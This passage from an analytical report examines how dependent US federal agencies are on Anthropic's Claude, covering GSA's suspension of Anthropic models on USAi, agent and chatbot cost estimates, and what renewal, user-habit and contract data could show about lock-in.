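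USAi also makes agencies dependent on GSA, which suspended every Anthropic model on the platform on the day of the president's order. Staff who used USAi could at least switch to another company's model on the same site.

### Rising bills

Agencies that find it hard to switch will also find it harder to control their costs. *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) summarises estimates of federal AI costs that the consulting firm McKinsey published in October 2026. According to these estimates, AI agents use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot uses to answer a basic question, while the cost of a given level of AI capability has fallen about tenfold a year. McKinsey sells advice on problems like this one, so it has an interest in making them look serious.

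If both estimates are right, an agency that replaced a chatbot task with an agent over a year would pay between half as much and three times as much for it. But it would get the full tenfold saving only by switching to the cheapest model with the same capability, which might be a smaller Claude model or a rival's. An agency whose staff insisted on the newest and largest Claude would save much less, since Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 only 20% below its predecessor.

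### What evidence would settle the question?

Renewal figures alone wouldn't show dependence, since an agency might keep paying for Claude because it works well. Comparing agencies that had only Claude with agencies that had several chatbots would help. If 80% of the first group paid to keep Claude and only 40% of the second did, the difference would suggest that the lack of a ready alternative mattered. Preference could still explain some of the difference, since the agencies that liked Claude most may have been less interested in trying anything else.

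Data on individual users would be better evidence of habit. Between November 2026 and the end of February 2027, an agency with both products pays for every question its staff ask Claude, but only 47 cents in total for Gemini. Managers therefore have a good reason to steer staff to Gemini. If staff switch without much complaint, their habits are weak. If they resist, and new employees prefer Gemini while long-time users stay with Claude, that would suggest the resistance comes from habit rather than Claude's quality.

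HHS and the State Department could also publish details of their March 2026 switch, including how many hours it took and how many people returned to Claude when they could. When HHS holds its competition, the bids should show whether it has been paying more to stay with Anthropic than a rival would charge for similar work.

Federal contract databases record most purchases above a small threshold, so they should show many of the agencies that start paying for Claude. The State Department's $18,960 order became public this way. The databases won't show how many people use Claude or what else those people have tried, which is information that Anthropic and the agencies hold.
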